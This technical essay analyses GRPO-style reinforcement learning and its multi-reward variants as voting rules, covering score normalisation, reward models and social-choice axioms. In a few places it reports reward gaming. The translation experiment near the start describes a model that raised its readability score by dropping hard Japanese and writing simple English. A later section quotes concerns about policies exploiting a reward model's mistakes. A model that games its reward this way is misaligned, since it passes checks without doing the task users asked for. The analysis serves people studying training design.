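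In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with separate scores for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead. Under MO-GRPO, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A judge model rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the starting model's 68.8% of the time, and GRPO's better 35.6% of the time.

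Much of that failure came from a readability score that didn't penalise the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added such a penalty, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time, and it preferred MO-GRPO's to the starting model's 74.0% of the time.

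### How a third answer decides between two others

Normalising the scores before adding them makes the comparison between two answers depend on the other answers in the group. Suppose answer A scores 0 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, written (0, 1), and answer B scores (1, 0).

| Group | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | none |
| A, B and C = (10, 0) | 0.60 | −1.30 | 0.70 |
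| A, B and D = (0, 10) | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If training normalises the scores on each criterion before adding them, A and B tie on their own. Adding C to the group puts A ahead because C widens the spread of scores on the first criterion. B's one-point lead there shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.22, while A's lead on the second criterion is 2.12. Adding D instead puts B ahead because D widens the spread on the second criterion. If training adds the scores first, A and B both total 1 and tie in all three groups.

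This gives the model's own samples more influence over the result than in standard GRPO, because they can change the order of two answers even when every score is fixed. Training will tend to favour A over B if the model often produces answers like C, and B over A if it often produces answers like D.

In a group of two answers, GDPO's normalisation gives the better answer on each criterion +1 and the worse one −1, unless they tie, so GDPO amounts to a majority vote among the criteria. If the only criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer that is nine points more helpful ties with one that is 0.001 points more harmless. With three criteria, the majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

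### Small differences and serious violations

Larger groups have the same problem with trivial differences. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that criteria settle at different speeds during training. Once nearly every answer does well on a criterion, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, but GDPO scales them up to the same spread as differences on other criteria. In one of their examples with four answers, noise of ±0.05 on a settled criterion becomes ±1.41, while the one answer that succeeds on the other criterion gets 1.73 there. If the noise counts against that answer, its total is 0.32, lower than the 0.84 for an answer that fails the other criterion but benefits from the noise.

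Adding first doesn't solve this. When a model is only beginning to learn a criterion, its gains on that criterion may be as small as the noise in its scores on one it has already learned. He et al. give an example in which the two cancel, so the answer with the real improvement gets an advantage of zero. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for single rewards that, after division by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. This result also applies here.

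Equal weighting can also give too little weight to a criterion that ought to act as a veto. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as one of five scores, so an unsafe answer can still have a positive advantage. The penalty also shrinks as violations become more common. If one answer in eight violates safety, its normalised safety score is −2.65, and an average above 0.66 on the other four scores outweighs it. If half the answers violate safety, the penalty is only −1, and an average above 0.25 is enough.

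One remedy is to make one score conditional on another. If helpfulness counts only when harmlessness is at least 0.5, the third answer in the original example scores zero on both criteria, and the second wins whether the scores are normalised or added first. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition when training a model with GDPO to turn music files into programs, which are scored for faithfulness and readability. If a program doesn't run, the same penalty replaces both scores.

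### NVIDIA's experiments

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO mainly because adding scores before normalising them discards information. With two answers and two pass-or-fail criteria, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the answers' totals are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). GDPO gives advantages twice as large for (0, 2), where one answer is better on both criteria, as for the other two pairs. The mean-only version makes the same distinction in groups of two, but GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values when there are more answers or more criteria.

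More distinct advantage values aren't necessarily better. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions, that when scores are added before normalising, an answer's individual scores affect its advantage only through their total. They regard this as a defect, but a developer would want it if the total really measures an answer's worth.

GDPO's extra distinctions partly reflect how rarely answers pass each criterion. Suppose four answers score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on two criteria. The first three have the same total, but GDPO gives the first a sum of 0.73 and the next two 0.42 each, because only one answer passed the first criterion while two passed the second. GDPO also doesn't separate every case that Liu and colleagues suggest it does. In their example with three answers, the first two pass only the first criterion and the third passes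 only the second. Each answer's two normalised scores are opposites, so every sum is still zero.

Their first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Each group had four answers, and the results are averages over five runs. Accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO, and 0% with the mean-only version.

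The second experiment used mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
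| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both criteria, but neither matched the starting model's accuracy. Before training, 71% to 92% of answers were too long, so both methods lost some accuracy in making answers shorter.

The formulas help explain GDPO's tighter control of length. In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, one of which is too long, GRPO gives both the long correct answer and a short wrong one an advantage of −0.88. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the short wrong answer −0.74, and it gives the long correct one −2.87 because no other answer breaks the limit. This doesn't explain why GDPO's accuracy was also higher.

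When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest answers grew sharply, while the model trained with GDPO kept improving on both measures. They call this a partial training collapse and attribute it to inaccurate advantages under GRPO. The experiment doesn't show how much of GDPO's benefit came from having more distinct advantage values and how much came from the change in each criterion's weight.

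Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Awarding the length point only to correct answers worked better. With that change, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on the AIME, above the starting model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of its answers too long.

A third experiment added a score for code that runs without errors. With three criteria, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. On the CodeContests problems, for example, the bug rate was 2.5% with GDPO and 3.9% with GRPO.

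### Later comparisons

Other researchers' results are more mixed. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on tool calling (BFCL-v3) and on helpfulness and harmlessness. Work by He and colleagues used a later version of the tool-calling test (BFCL-v4), and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined seven scores for programming.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO |
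|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, BFCL-v3, correct format | 3 billion | 64.4% | 93.8% |
| Tool calling, BFCL-v3, accuracy | 3 billion | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, average score on Alpaca | 3 billion | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Tool calling, BFCL-v4, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling, BFCL-v4, accuracy | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming, average over four tests | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
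| Programming, average over four tests | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO's clearest advantage is in learning a required format. The order made almost no difference in the helpfulness and harmlessness test, which is the closest to a conflict between human values. On two other collections of prompts, the averages differed by at most 0.01. In visual reasoning, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 2% from using GDPO instead of GRPO.

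### Other ways to balance the criteria

The simplest alternative is to fix the scales in advance. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each score's mean and standard deviation from older translation data and used those values throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, and neither model neglected accuracy for readability. With fixed scales, a point on one criterion always has the same value relative to a point on the other, so adding a third answer cannot reverse the order of A and B. But scales estimated from one collection of texts may not suit another, which Ichihara and colleagues say can make learning unstable.

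He et al. keep GDPO's order but weight each criterion by its score's standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. A criterion therefore counts for less once the answers score alike on it. On BFCL-v4, this raised GDPO's accuracy to 34.0% for the smaller model and 36.6% for the larger. The same weighting could be dangerous for harmlessness. If 99% of answers pass a harmlessness check and 50% pass a helpfulness check, harmlessness gets only about 9% of the weight, even if the remaining violations are serious.

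GDPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the totals and changes only what they are divided by, so the third answer in the original example still wins, but the amount each prompt counts changes. Standard GRPO fixes the sum of a group's squared advantages at G. With two criteria, the sum under GDPO is 2G(1 + ρ) before the batch step, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. In the original example ρ is −0.91, so the sum is 0.55, compared with 12 if the criteria had agreed perfectly. GDPO therefore favours the compromise but pushes towards it only weakly, because prompts on which the criteria conflict count least.

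CorrGRPO does the opposite, making the update larger when criteria conflict, because it divides the centred totals by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, which is √(2 + 2ρ) for two criteria. It averaged 28.1% on the programming tests with the smallest model and 51.5% with the largest, better than both GRPO and GDPO.

Liang and colleagues train a separate policy for each criterion, and another that represents failure on any of them, then combine the policies by logarithmic pooling. Users can change the weights after training. In theory, apart from the penalty for failures, this gives the same result as adding the weighted scores first, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. In practice, each policy learns from its own normalised advantages, so the scores' units matter less. The method averaged 3.41 on the Alpaca test of helpfulness and harmlessness, against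 3.26 for GRPO.

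## The view that preferences are settled before GRPO begins

The accounts so far place the voters inside GRPO, in the starting model, the samples, the prompts or the criteria. The fourth account places them earlier, among the people who label answers, write tests or draft guidelines. These people disagree, and someone turns their disagreement into a score before GRPO begins. On this view, GRPO is just an efficient way to raise that score.

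### Why GRPO might add nothing of its own

Subtracting the group mean may only reduce noise, though it looks like a contest between answers. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 101 and 100, and the policy is described by the log-odds of the better answer. Sampling the better answer raises the log-odds by half its reward, 50.5, and sampling the other lowers them by 50. The average update is an increase of 0.25, which is tiny compared with the individual updates. Subtracting the mean reward, 100.5, from both rewards keeps the same average and removes the noise, because every sample then raises the log-odds by exactly 0.25.

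As the discussion of the model's own samples showed, any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer cancels out of the expected update. The group mean does include the sampled answer's own reward, but *Dr. Kernel* (2026) confirms that this only shortens the expected step, by a factor of 1 − 1/G. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the argument holds only if each answer's reward doesn't depend on the rest of the group.

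Dividing by the standard deviation can look equally harmless. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an adaptive step size. When a group's rewards are 0 or 1, standard GRPO and the mean-only version both follow the contrast between right and wrong answers described earlier, and Bay and Yearick show that the two updates differ only in length. For other rewards, *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's update approaches the direction of the ordinary policy gradient as the group size G grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

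Across several prompts, the different step lengths do change the objective, which becomes a sum of rescaled pass rates (standard GRPO uses the arcsine for the rescaling). Davis and Recht argue that this change may not matter, because every rescaling they consider is increasing. If the model is flexible enough and training finds the best policy, they all lead to a 100% pass rate on every prompt. Davis and Recht compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard ways of penalising a classifier's errors, which produce comparable classifiers when there is enough data.

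If both arguments hold, GRPO's machinery affects how fast and how smoothly training proceeds, and the reward alone determines where it ends.

### How a reward model counts votes

When the reward comes from a model fitted to human choices, the voting rule is known to be Borda count. Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and train the reward model without information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Hidden context can also include the annotators' instructions, as when one dataset mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. The paper proves that a reward model trained in this way ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace related results to work by Ernst Zermelo.

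The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a score r and predicts that a person prefers y to z with probability s(r(y) − r(z)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who actually prefer y to z. Training chooses the scores that maximise the average of

P(y, z) · log s(r(y) − r(z))

over pairs drawn from the distribution of answers that annotators see. The derivative of this average with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average, over opponents z, of P(y, z) − s(r(y) − r(z)). At the best scores the derivative is zero, so

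average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of s(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side depends only on r(y), since the opponents and their scores are the same for every answer, and it increases with r(y). One answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another if and only if it has a higher reward, which proves the theorem.

The five-voter election shows what the fitted model gets right and wrong. Three voters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If annotators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

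| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the predicted probability that A beats B is below one half, although three of the five voters prefer A. But each answer's average win rate is correct, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. GRPO with this reward therefore ranks B above A in every group that contains both. If a pairwise judge chose as a random voter would, and the penalty were very small, training would move toward A instead.

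A small change in how developers prepare the labels can reverse the result without any change to GRPO's settings. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the model, treating the minority's choices as noise. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Answer A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the same five voters now get A.

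The theorem describes an idealised reward model:

- The developer knows the true share of annotators who prefer each answer in every pair, which would take unlimited data.
- Each answer can have any score, independently of the others. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report that this can even make it rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.
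- A finite set of best scores exists. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, its score grows without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores.
- The ranking is relative to the answers that annotators compare, and adding near-copies of one answer can change it.

Real reward models therefore only approximate the Borda rule. The theorem also determines only the order of the scores, but standard GRPO uses only that order when groups have two answers and each answer's reward is fixed.

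Borda scores leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are in this high-income group and lose 1 point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 points each, showing it would raise the average by 1.2 points. A reward model fitted to their choices would still score it lower, because four users in five prefer something else. If users gave ratings instead, a model fitted by least squares would recover the average ratings and score the information higher.

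No fitting method can fully fix this, because, as Halpern and colleagues show, two populations can split between two answers in the same proportions and still differ in which answer gives the higher average benefit. They also consider the case where each person's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with η measuring how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. They report that, for large η, the best answer can provide at least about η times the average benefit of the answer that the reward model ranks first. With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning, whose target without a penalty is the maximal lottery, achieves that limit.

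### Whose judgement each reward carries

An answer checker applies the judgement of whoever wrote the solutions or tests. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of DeepSeek-R1, quotes the reason for using only rule-based rewards in R1-Zero: a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking", in which the model being trained exploits the scorer's mistakes. There is no disagreement about the answer to a sum, but whoever writes the tests for a program decides what counts as working, and a user who cares about readable code has no say unless someone writes a test for readability.

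A reward model reflects the judgement of the people or models that labelled its training data. In R1's later stage, these labels came from DeepSeek-V3. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) fits its reward model to human preferences and uses its score in GRPO. Its theorem on recovering those preferences starts from a pair of answers where "the human prefers" one, so it assumes that any disagreement between people has already been resolved. Some reward models reflect only the developer's wishes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions one that limits the length of answers, and reports that the language model performed better without the limit.

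Written rubrics divide the judgement between an author and a grader. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model researches the topic and writes a list of requirements, a judge model marks each as met or not, and the reward is the share met. Every requirement counts equally, so a rubric with six items on completeness and two on tone gives completeness three times the weight, whether or not anyone intended that. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the rubric writer on human preferences and gives each item an explicit weight. People influence that reward indirectly, through the model that writes the rubric, while another model does the grading.

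A judge model can also score answers without a rubric, or grade its own family's work. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model, with voting, to provide "self-feedback on open-ended questions". Taking the majority of six verdicts raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0% to 89.6%. Because the six votes are repeated samples from one model, they reduce random error but don't add a second point of view.

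| Reward source | Whose judgement it carries | Where disagreement is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Authors of solutions and tests | When they decide what counts as correct |
| Reward model | Annotators, or a model that labels in their place | When training fits one score to all their choices |
| Written rubric | The rubric's author and the model that grades it | In the choice and weight of the requirements |
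| Judge model | The judge's developers and the sources of its training data | In the judge's own training and instructions |

In all these cases the fourth account locates the voters before GRPO, but it fits less well when the judge changes during training. According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, DeepSeek-V4 replaces conventional reward models with a generative one on tasks that are hard to verify. The model under training acts as its own judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, adds that this reduces the need for human annotation but still requires rubric-guided evaluation data. People's preferences enter through those data, but the resulting standard can shift as the policy does. *RUBRIC-ARROW* also trains its judge with GRPO, but it finishes training the judge before using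 it to train a policy, so the account still applies.

### Three ways the equal-optimum argument fails

Davis and Recht's argument assumes a model that can represent the best policy and a training run that finds it. They also say the practical effect of the rescaling is hard to guess when there are several questions.

Prompts share parameters, so a model may be unable to answer all of them perfectly. Applying an increasing function to pass rates preserves their order on one prompt, but it can change the order of their sums across prompts. Suppose a small model can end training in one of two states. In the first, it passes 60% of the time on one user's prompt and 50% on another's. In the second, it passes 98% and 10% of the time. The first state scores higher under the mean-only version, because its pass rates add up to 1.10 instead of 1.08. The second scores higher under standard GRPO with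 large groups, with an arcsine sum of 3.50 against 3.34. Both users' rewards are the same in either method, so the difference in how well the model serves each user comes from the normalisation.

A penalty prevents pass rates from reaching 100%, and the policy then stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference policy. The balance depends on the slope of the rescaled objective. For a prompt with a starting pass rate of 10%, rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's stationary condition gives these final pass rates:

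| Penalty strength β | Mean-only version | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 83.8% |
| 0.04 | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

This failure matters little in the many runs that use a tiny penalty or none.

Stopping early matters in more of them, because no one trains a model until every pass rate has settled. Suppose two prompts have starting pass rates of 10% and 2%, each has its own parameter, and both are trained with large groups until the first reaches 50%. The second will then be at 4.9% with standard GRPO and at 2.7% with the mean-only version. With more training, both methods would approach 100% on both prompts, but a developer who stops here releases a model that fails the second user at least 95% of the time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a typical short run, with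 a single pass through the training prompts. It also uses a β of 0.1, so two of the three failures can occur together.

### Three users and two answers

These failures concern how GRPO weighs one prompt against another. A harder case for the fourth account is a single prompt on which users disagree. Suppose two users each score answer *a* at 0.6 and answer *b* at 0.5, while a third scores *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. Majority rule chooses *a*, because two of the three users prefer it, though only slightly. The utilitarian rule chooses *b*, which has an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.4 for *a*.

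Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often, with β = 0.04 and groups of two. The only other input to Vojnovic and Yun's formula for two answers is the preference margin, which depends on how the users' scores reach GRPO.

If the developer averages the three users' scores first, *b* beats *a* by 1 every time, and *a* ends with a probability of about 2%.

If one randomly chosen user scores both answers, *a* wins whenever that user is one of the first two, which happens two times in three. The margin is 1/3 in favour of *a*, and *a* ends at about 94%.

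If a separate random user scores each answer, *a* wins only when both scorers come from the first two users. The chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so *b* wins 5/9 of the time, a margin of 1/9. *a* ends at about 15%.

The table also covers very large groups, the mean-only version, and a reward model fitted to the users' choices. The reward model learns only that two users in three prefer *a*, so it scores *a* higher by log 2, or 0.69. Each entry is the final probability of *a*.

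| How the reward is produced | Standard GRPO, G = 2 | Standard GRPO, very large G | Mean-only version, G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three users' scores | 2% | 0.04% | 13% |
| One random user scores the whole group | 94% | 99.6% | 13% |
| A separate random user scores each answer | 15% | 2% | 13% |
| Reward model fitted to the users' choices | 98% | 99.96% | 95% |

The users are the same in every row. In the mean-only version, it makes no difference where averaging happens, because the expected update depends only on each answer's average score. The first three rows agree, as the baseline argument predicts. In standard GRPO, when a group's scores come from one user, the division gives a weak preference the same force as a strong one, and adding up many such groups amounts to a majority vote. When the scores are already averages, they reflect the third user's strong preference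 before the division.

Separate scorers don't guarantee a utilitarian result in groups of two, as the earlier example of the compromise and the bolder answer showed. If the third user scored *a* at 0.55 instead of 0, *b* would still have the higher average, but *a* would end at 94% in groups of two and about 5% in very large ones.

The fourth account is therefore right about the first and last rows, where the averaging or the fitting determines the winning answer and GRPO trains the model to give that answer nearly always. It's wrong about the second row if training uses standard GRPO, because no earlier stage has combined those users' scores and GRPO's normalisation turns them into a majority vote.

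### What real pipelines do

Published pipelines mostly resemble the first and last rows, with a single checker, reward model or judge scoring every answer in the group. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for open-ended tasks in its GRPO comparisons, where a judge gives each answer one overall score without reference to the others. A reward model fitted to annotators' choices belongs in the last row and one fitted to their ratings belongs in the first, so the developer's decision about which to collect could move *a* from 98% to 2%. A judge model whose verdicts vary from one call to the next would come closer to the third row if those verdicts varied the way users do.

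The case in the second row is rarer. Wang and colleagues' personalised training comes closest to it, because each group's rewards come from one user's records. But their prompts describe the user, so the model can learn to give different users different answers.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes keeping users' preferences separate until after training. The method learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each annotator as a weighted combination of them. When someone asks a question, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. Freedman argues that this lets people inspect and change the rule for combining preferences, which a pooled reward model hides. In a trial with simulated annotators from different centuries, the voting rule and the make-up of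 the jury both substantially affected the outcome.

DeepSeek's public documents don't give enough detail to place its current models in the table. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026) states that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for the later stage of training, and that a small portion may be based on user input. The card doesn't give the number of annotators, their instructions or any procedure for resolving their disagreements. NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek's V4-Pro lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

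## Which properties of a fair voting rule GRPO has

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by checking which axioms, or properties that a fair rule should have, each rule satisfies. Which axioms GRPO satisfies often depends on who scores the answers. One fixed reward may apply to everyone, one user may score a whole group of answers, or a different user may score each answer.

The stationary policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by 1/(1 − A/β), where A is the answer's expected advantage. The multiplier grows with A, so training favours whichever of two answers has the higher expected advantage. The numerical examples below use β = 0.04 and, unless stated otherwise, a starting model that produces every answer equally often.

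### Scale, zero point and intensity

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, as the first worked example showed. Vojnovic and Yun point out that adding the same number to every reward also leaves them unchanged, since the mean moves by the same amount. With the mean-only version and RLHF, adding a number still has no effect, but multiplying does.

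The invariance stops a user from gaining influence by inflating every score. It also removes information about how strong each user's preferences are, which is why two users' slight preference could outweigh a third's strong one in the earlier three-user example.

Both effects require one scorer per group. Suppose half of a population scores answer *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, and a more generous half scores them at 10 and 9. Everyone prefers *a* by one point. If either half supplied all the scores, *a* would end at a probability of 98.0% in groups of two and 99.96% in very large groups. If a separate random user scores each answer, a derivation from the stationary condition gives 96.2% and 91.8% for the same group sizes. The gap between strict and generous scorers raises the standard deviation, and *b* beats *a* whenever a generous user scores *b* and a strict one scores *a*.

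This example violates population-consistency, which Brandl and Brandt define as the requirement that if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, their union must choose it too. GRPO satisfies the axiom when one user scores each group, because the expected advantage under a given policy is then an average over users. If the policy is stationary for both electorates, all answers have the same expected advantage within each electorate, and therefore within the union.

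### Agreement with the reward's order

A fair rule should also favour an answer that its voters rate more highly. The derivation for GRPO starts from a single group. Let the other G − 1 answers have mean reward m and variance v, and let one answer have reward m + x. The group's mean is m + x/G, so the answer lies x(G − 1)/G above it. The group's variance is (G − 1)(Gv + x²)/G². Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

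A = √(G − 1) · x / √(Gv + x²)

This rises with x whenever the other rewards differ, and it never exceeds √(G − 1). If two answers with fixed rewards are placed in turn among the same G − 1 others, the better-rewarded answer never gets the lower advantage, and in some groups it gets a higher one. Its expected advantage is therefore higher, and so is its multiplier. It may still end up less common if the starting model strongly favoured the other answer and β is large.

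The upper limit restricts how much an extreme score can raise its own answer's advantage, but the score can still erase nearly all the differences among the other answers' advantages. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the top reward becomes 1,000, that answer's advantage rises only to 1.73, but the second answer's advantage falls to −0.58 and its lead over the third shrinks from 0.89 to 0.002.

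The formula also implies unanimity, or Pareto optimality, which requires a rule to favour *a* over *b* if every voter prefers *a*. With the user who scores an answer and everything else about the group held fixed, that user scores *a* higher than *b*, so *a*'s advantage is at least as high as *b*'s. Averaging over users and groups preserves this inequality. By this derivation, GRPO satisfies unanimity at every group size, whether one user scores the whole group or each answer has its own scorer.

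### Third answers and Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how voters rate those two. With fixed rewards, the difference between two answers' advantages in a group is (r_i − r_j)/std(r). A third answer can change std(r), and therefore the size of the difference, but not its sign.

Adding a third answer can greatly change the ratio between two others. A derivation gives the exact policy for groups of two with fixed, distinct rewards. Let q be the combined starting probability of all answers above some reward level. Comparisons among those answers cancel, so the two-answer formula applied to q gives their combined final probability. If *a* earns more than *b* and there are no other answers, *a* ends about 50 times as common as *b*. Adding an answer *c* that earns more than either gives final probabilities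 of 97.4% for *c*, 1.33% for *a* and 1.30% for *b*. *a* is still more common than *b*, but the ratio falls from about 50 to 1.03. In RLHF the ratio between two answers never depends on a third, because it equals their starting ratio times exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A third answer can also reverse the order when voters disagree, as it did for the electorate with a pairwise judge and for answers scored on two criteria. Arrow's theorem explains why such reversals are hard to avoid. A rule that turns any combination of voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy both unanimity and independence only if one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

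Arrow's theorem is no obstacle when a single scalar reward is the only ballot. Ranking answers by that reward satisfies unanimity and independence, and makes the reward source the dictator. This is harmless when the source is an answer checker that grades arithmetic. If the reward represents many people, the theorem applies instead to the earlier step that combined their views. At that step, an ideal reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which satisfies unanimity but violates independence.

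Arrow's theorem also applies to standard GRPO when users take turns scoring whole groups, even though they give scores instead of rankings. If ranking answers by expected advantage satisfied independence, the order of *a* and *b* would depend only on the users' scores for those two answers. The ranking ignores each user's scale and zero point, so scores of 5 and 3 are equivalent to scores of 1 and 0. The order would then depend only on which answer each user prefers, as Arrow's theorem requires. The ranking satisfies unanimity and gives no user special power, so it must violate independence.

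Arrow's theorem does not apply to the mean-only version of GRPO because it averages scores on a common scale. This version satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator, but it assumes that a point from one user means as much as a point from another. The theorem also does not apply to Nash learning, because it produces a lottery over responses rather than a ranking.

### Clones

Language models can phrase the same advice in many ways, so it matters whether paraphrases affect the result. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Brandl and Brandt define cloning-consistency as the requirement that adding clones of one option not change the probabilities of the other options.

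GRPO with fixed rewards meets this standard when an answer is split into paraphrases that earn the same reward and whose starting probabilities add up to the original's. The split doesn't change the mix of rewards in a typical group, so the expected advantage A stays the same. Each paraphrase's final probability is its starting probability divided by 1 − A/β, so the final probabilities also add up to the original answer's.

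The condition fails if adding phrasings of a piece of advice raises its total probability in the starting model. Suppose two pieces of advice earn the same reward, and the starting model has nine phrasings of the first and one of the second, all ten equally likely. Training preserves the resulting 90% and 10% shares, although no user prefers the first to the second.

Clones can also enter through the reward model. In the five-voter election, B's Borda score was 0.7 and A's was 0.6. Suppose annotators with the same preferences as those voters instead compare A, C and four paraphrases of B, and split evenly between any two paraphrases. Each version of B now scores 0.58, because its easy wins against C are a smaller share of its comparisons. A still scores 0.6, so the reward model ranks A first and GRPO trains towards A.

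Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Four paraphrases in one region then split that region's weight. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, B leads again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method, with a small penalty on large scores, is robust to near-copies as long as people's preferences change gradually from one answer to a similar one. A developer must still choose how to measure similarity.

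Near-copies can also change the result of maximal lotteries, which ignore exact clones. Halpern and colleagues note that this can happen however close the copy is. Suppose people split evenly between *a* and *b*, so choosing each half the time is a maximal lottery. If we then add a paraphrase of *b* that ties with *b* and that 50.1% of people prefer to *a*, every maximal lottery gives *a* zero probability. In GRPO with a pairwise judge and groups of two, the penalty makes the change smaller. If the two versions of *b* share its original starting probability, *a* falls only from 50% to 49.4%.

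### Condorcet winners

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it assigns probability 1 to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. GRPO with a penalty can't do this exactly, because the penalty keeps the probabilities of the losing answers above zero. It can come close if a pairwise judge chooses as a random user would.

The derivation uses the limit on expected advantages. Let *a* be the Condorcet winner and m its smallest preference margin over any rival. In groups of two, the expected advantage of *a* is at least m(1 − π(a)), and in a stationary policy it must be below β. Therefore

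π(a) > 1 − β/m

For the earlier electorate, in which *a* won by margins of 0.10 and 0.20, the formula guarantees at least 60%, and the actual figure was 81%. If the narrowest margin is 0.04 or less, it guarantees nothing.

The same bound holds in very large groups if an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons with the rest of the group that it wins. Its reward then exceeds the group mean by half its average margin. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most one half, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage at least as large as the average margin.

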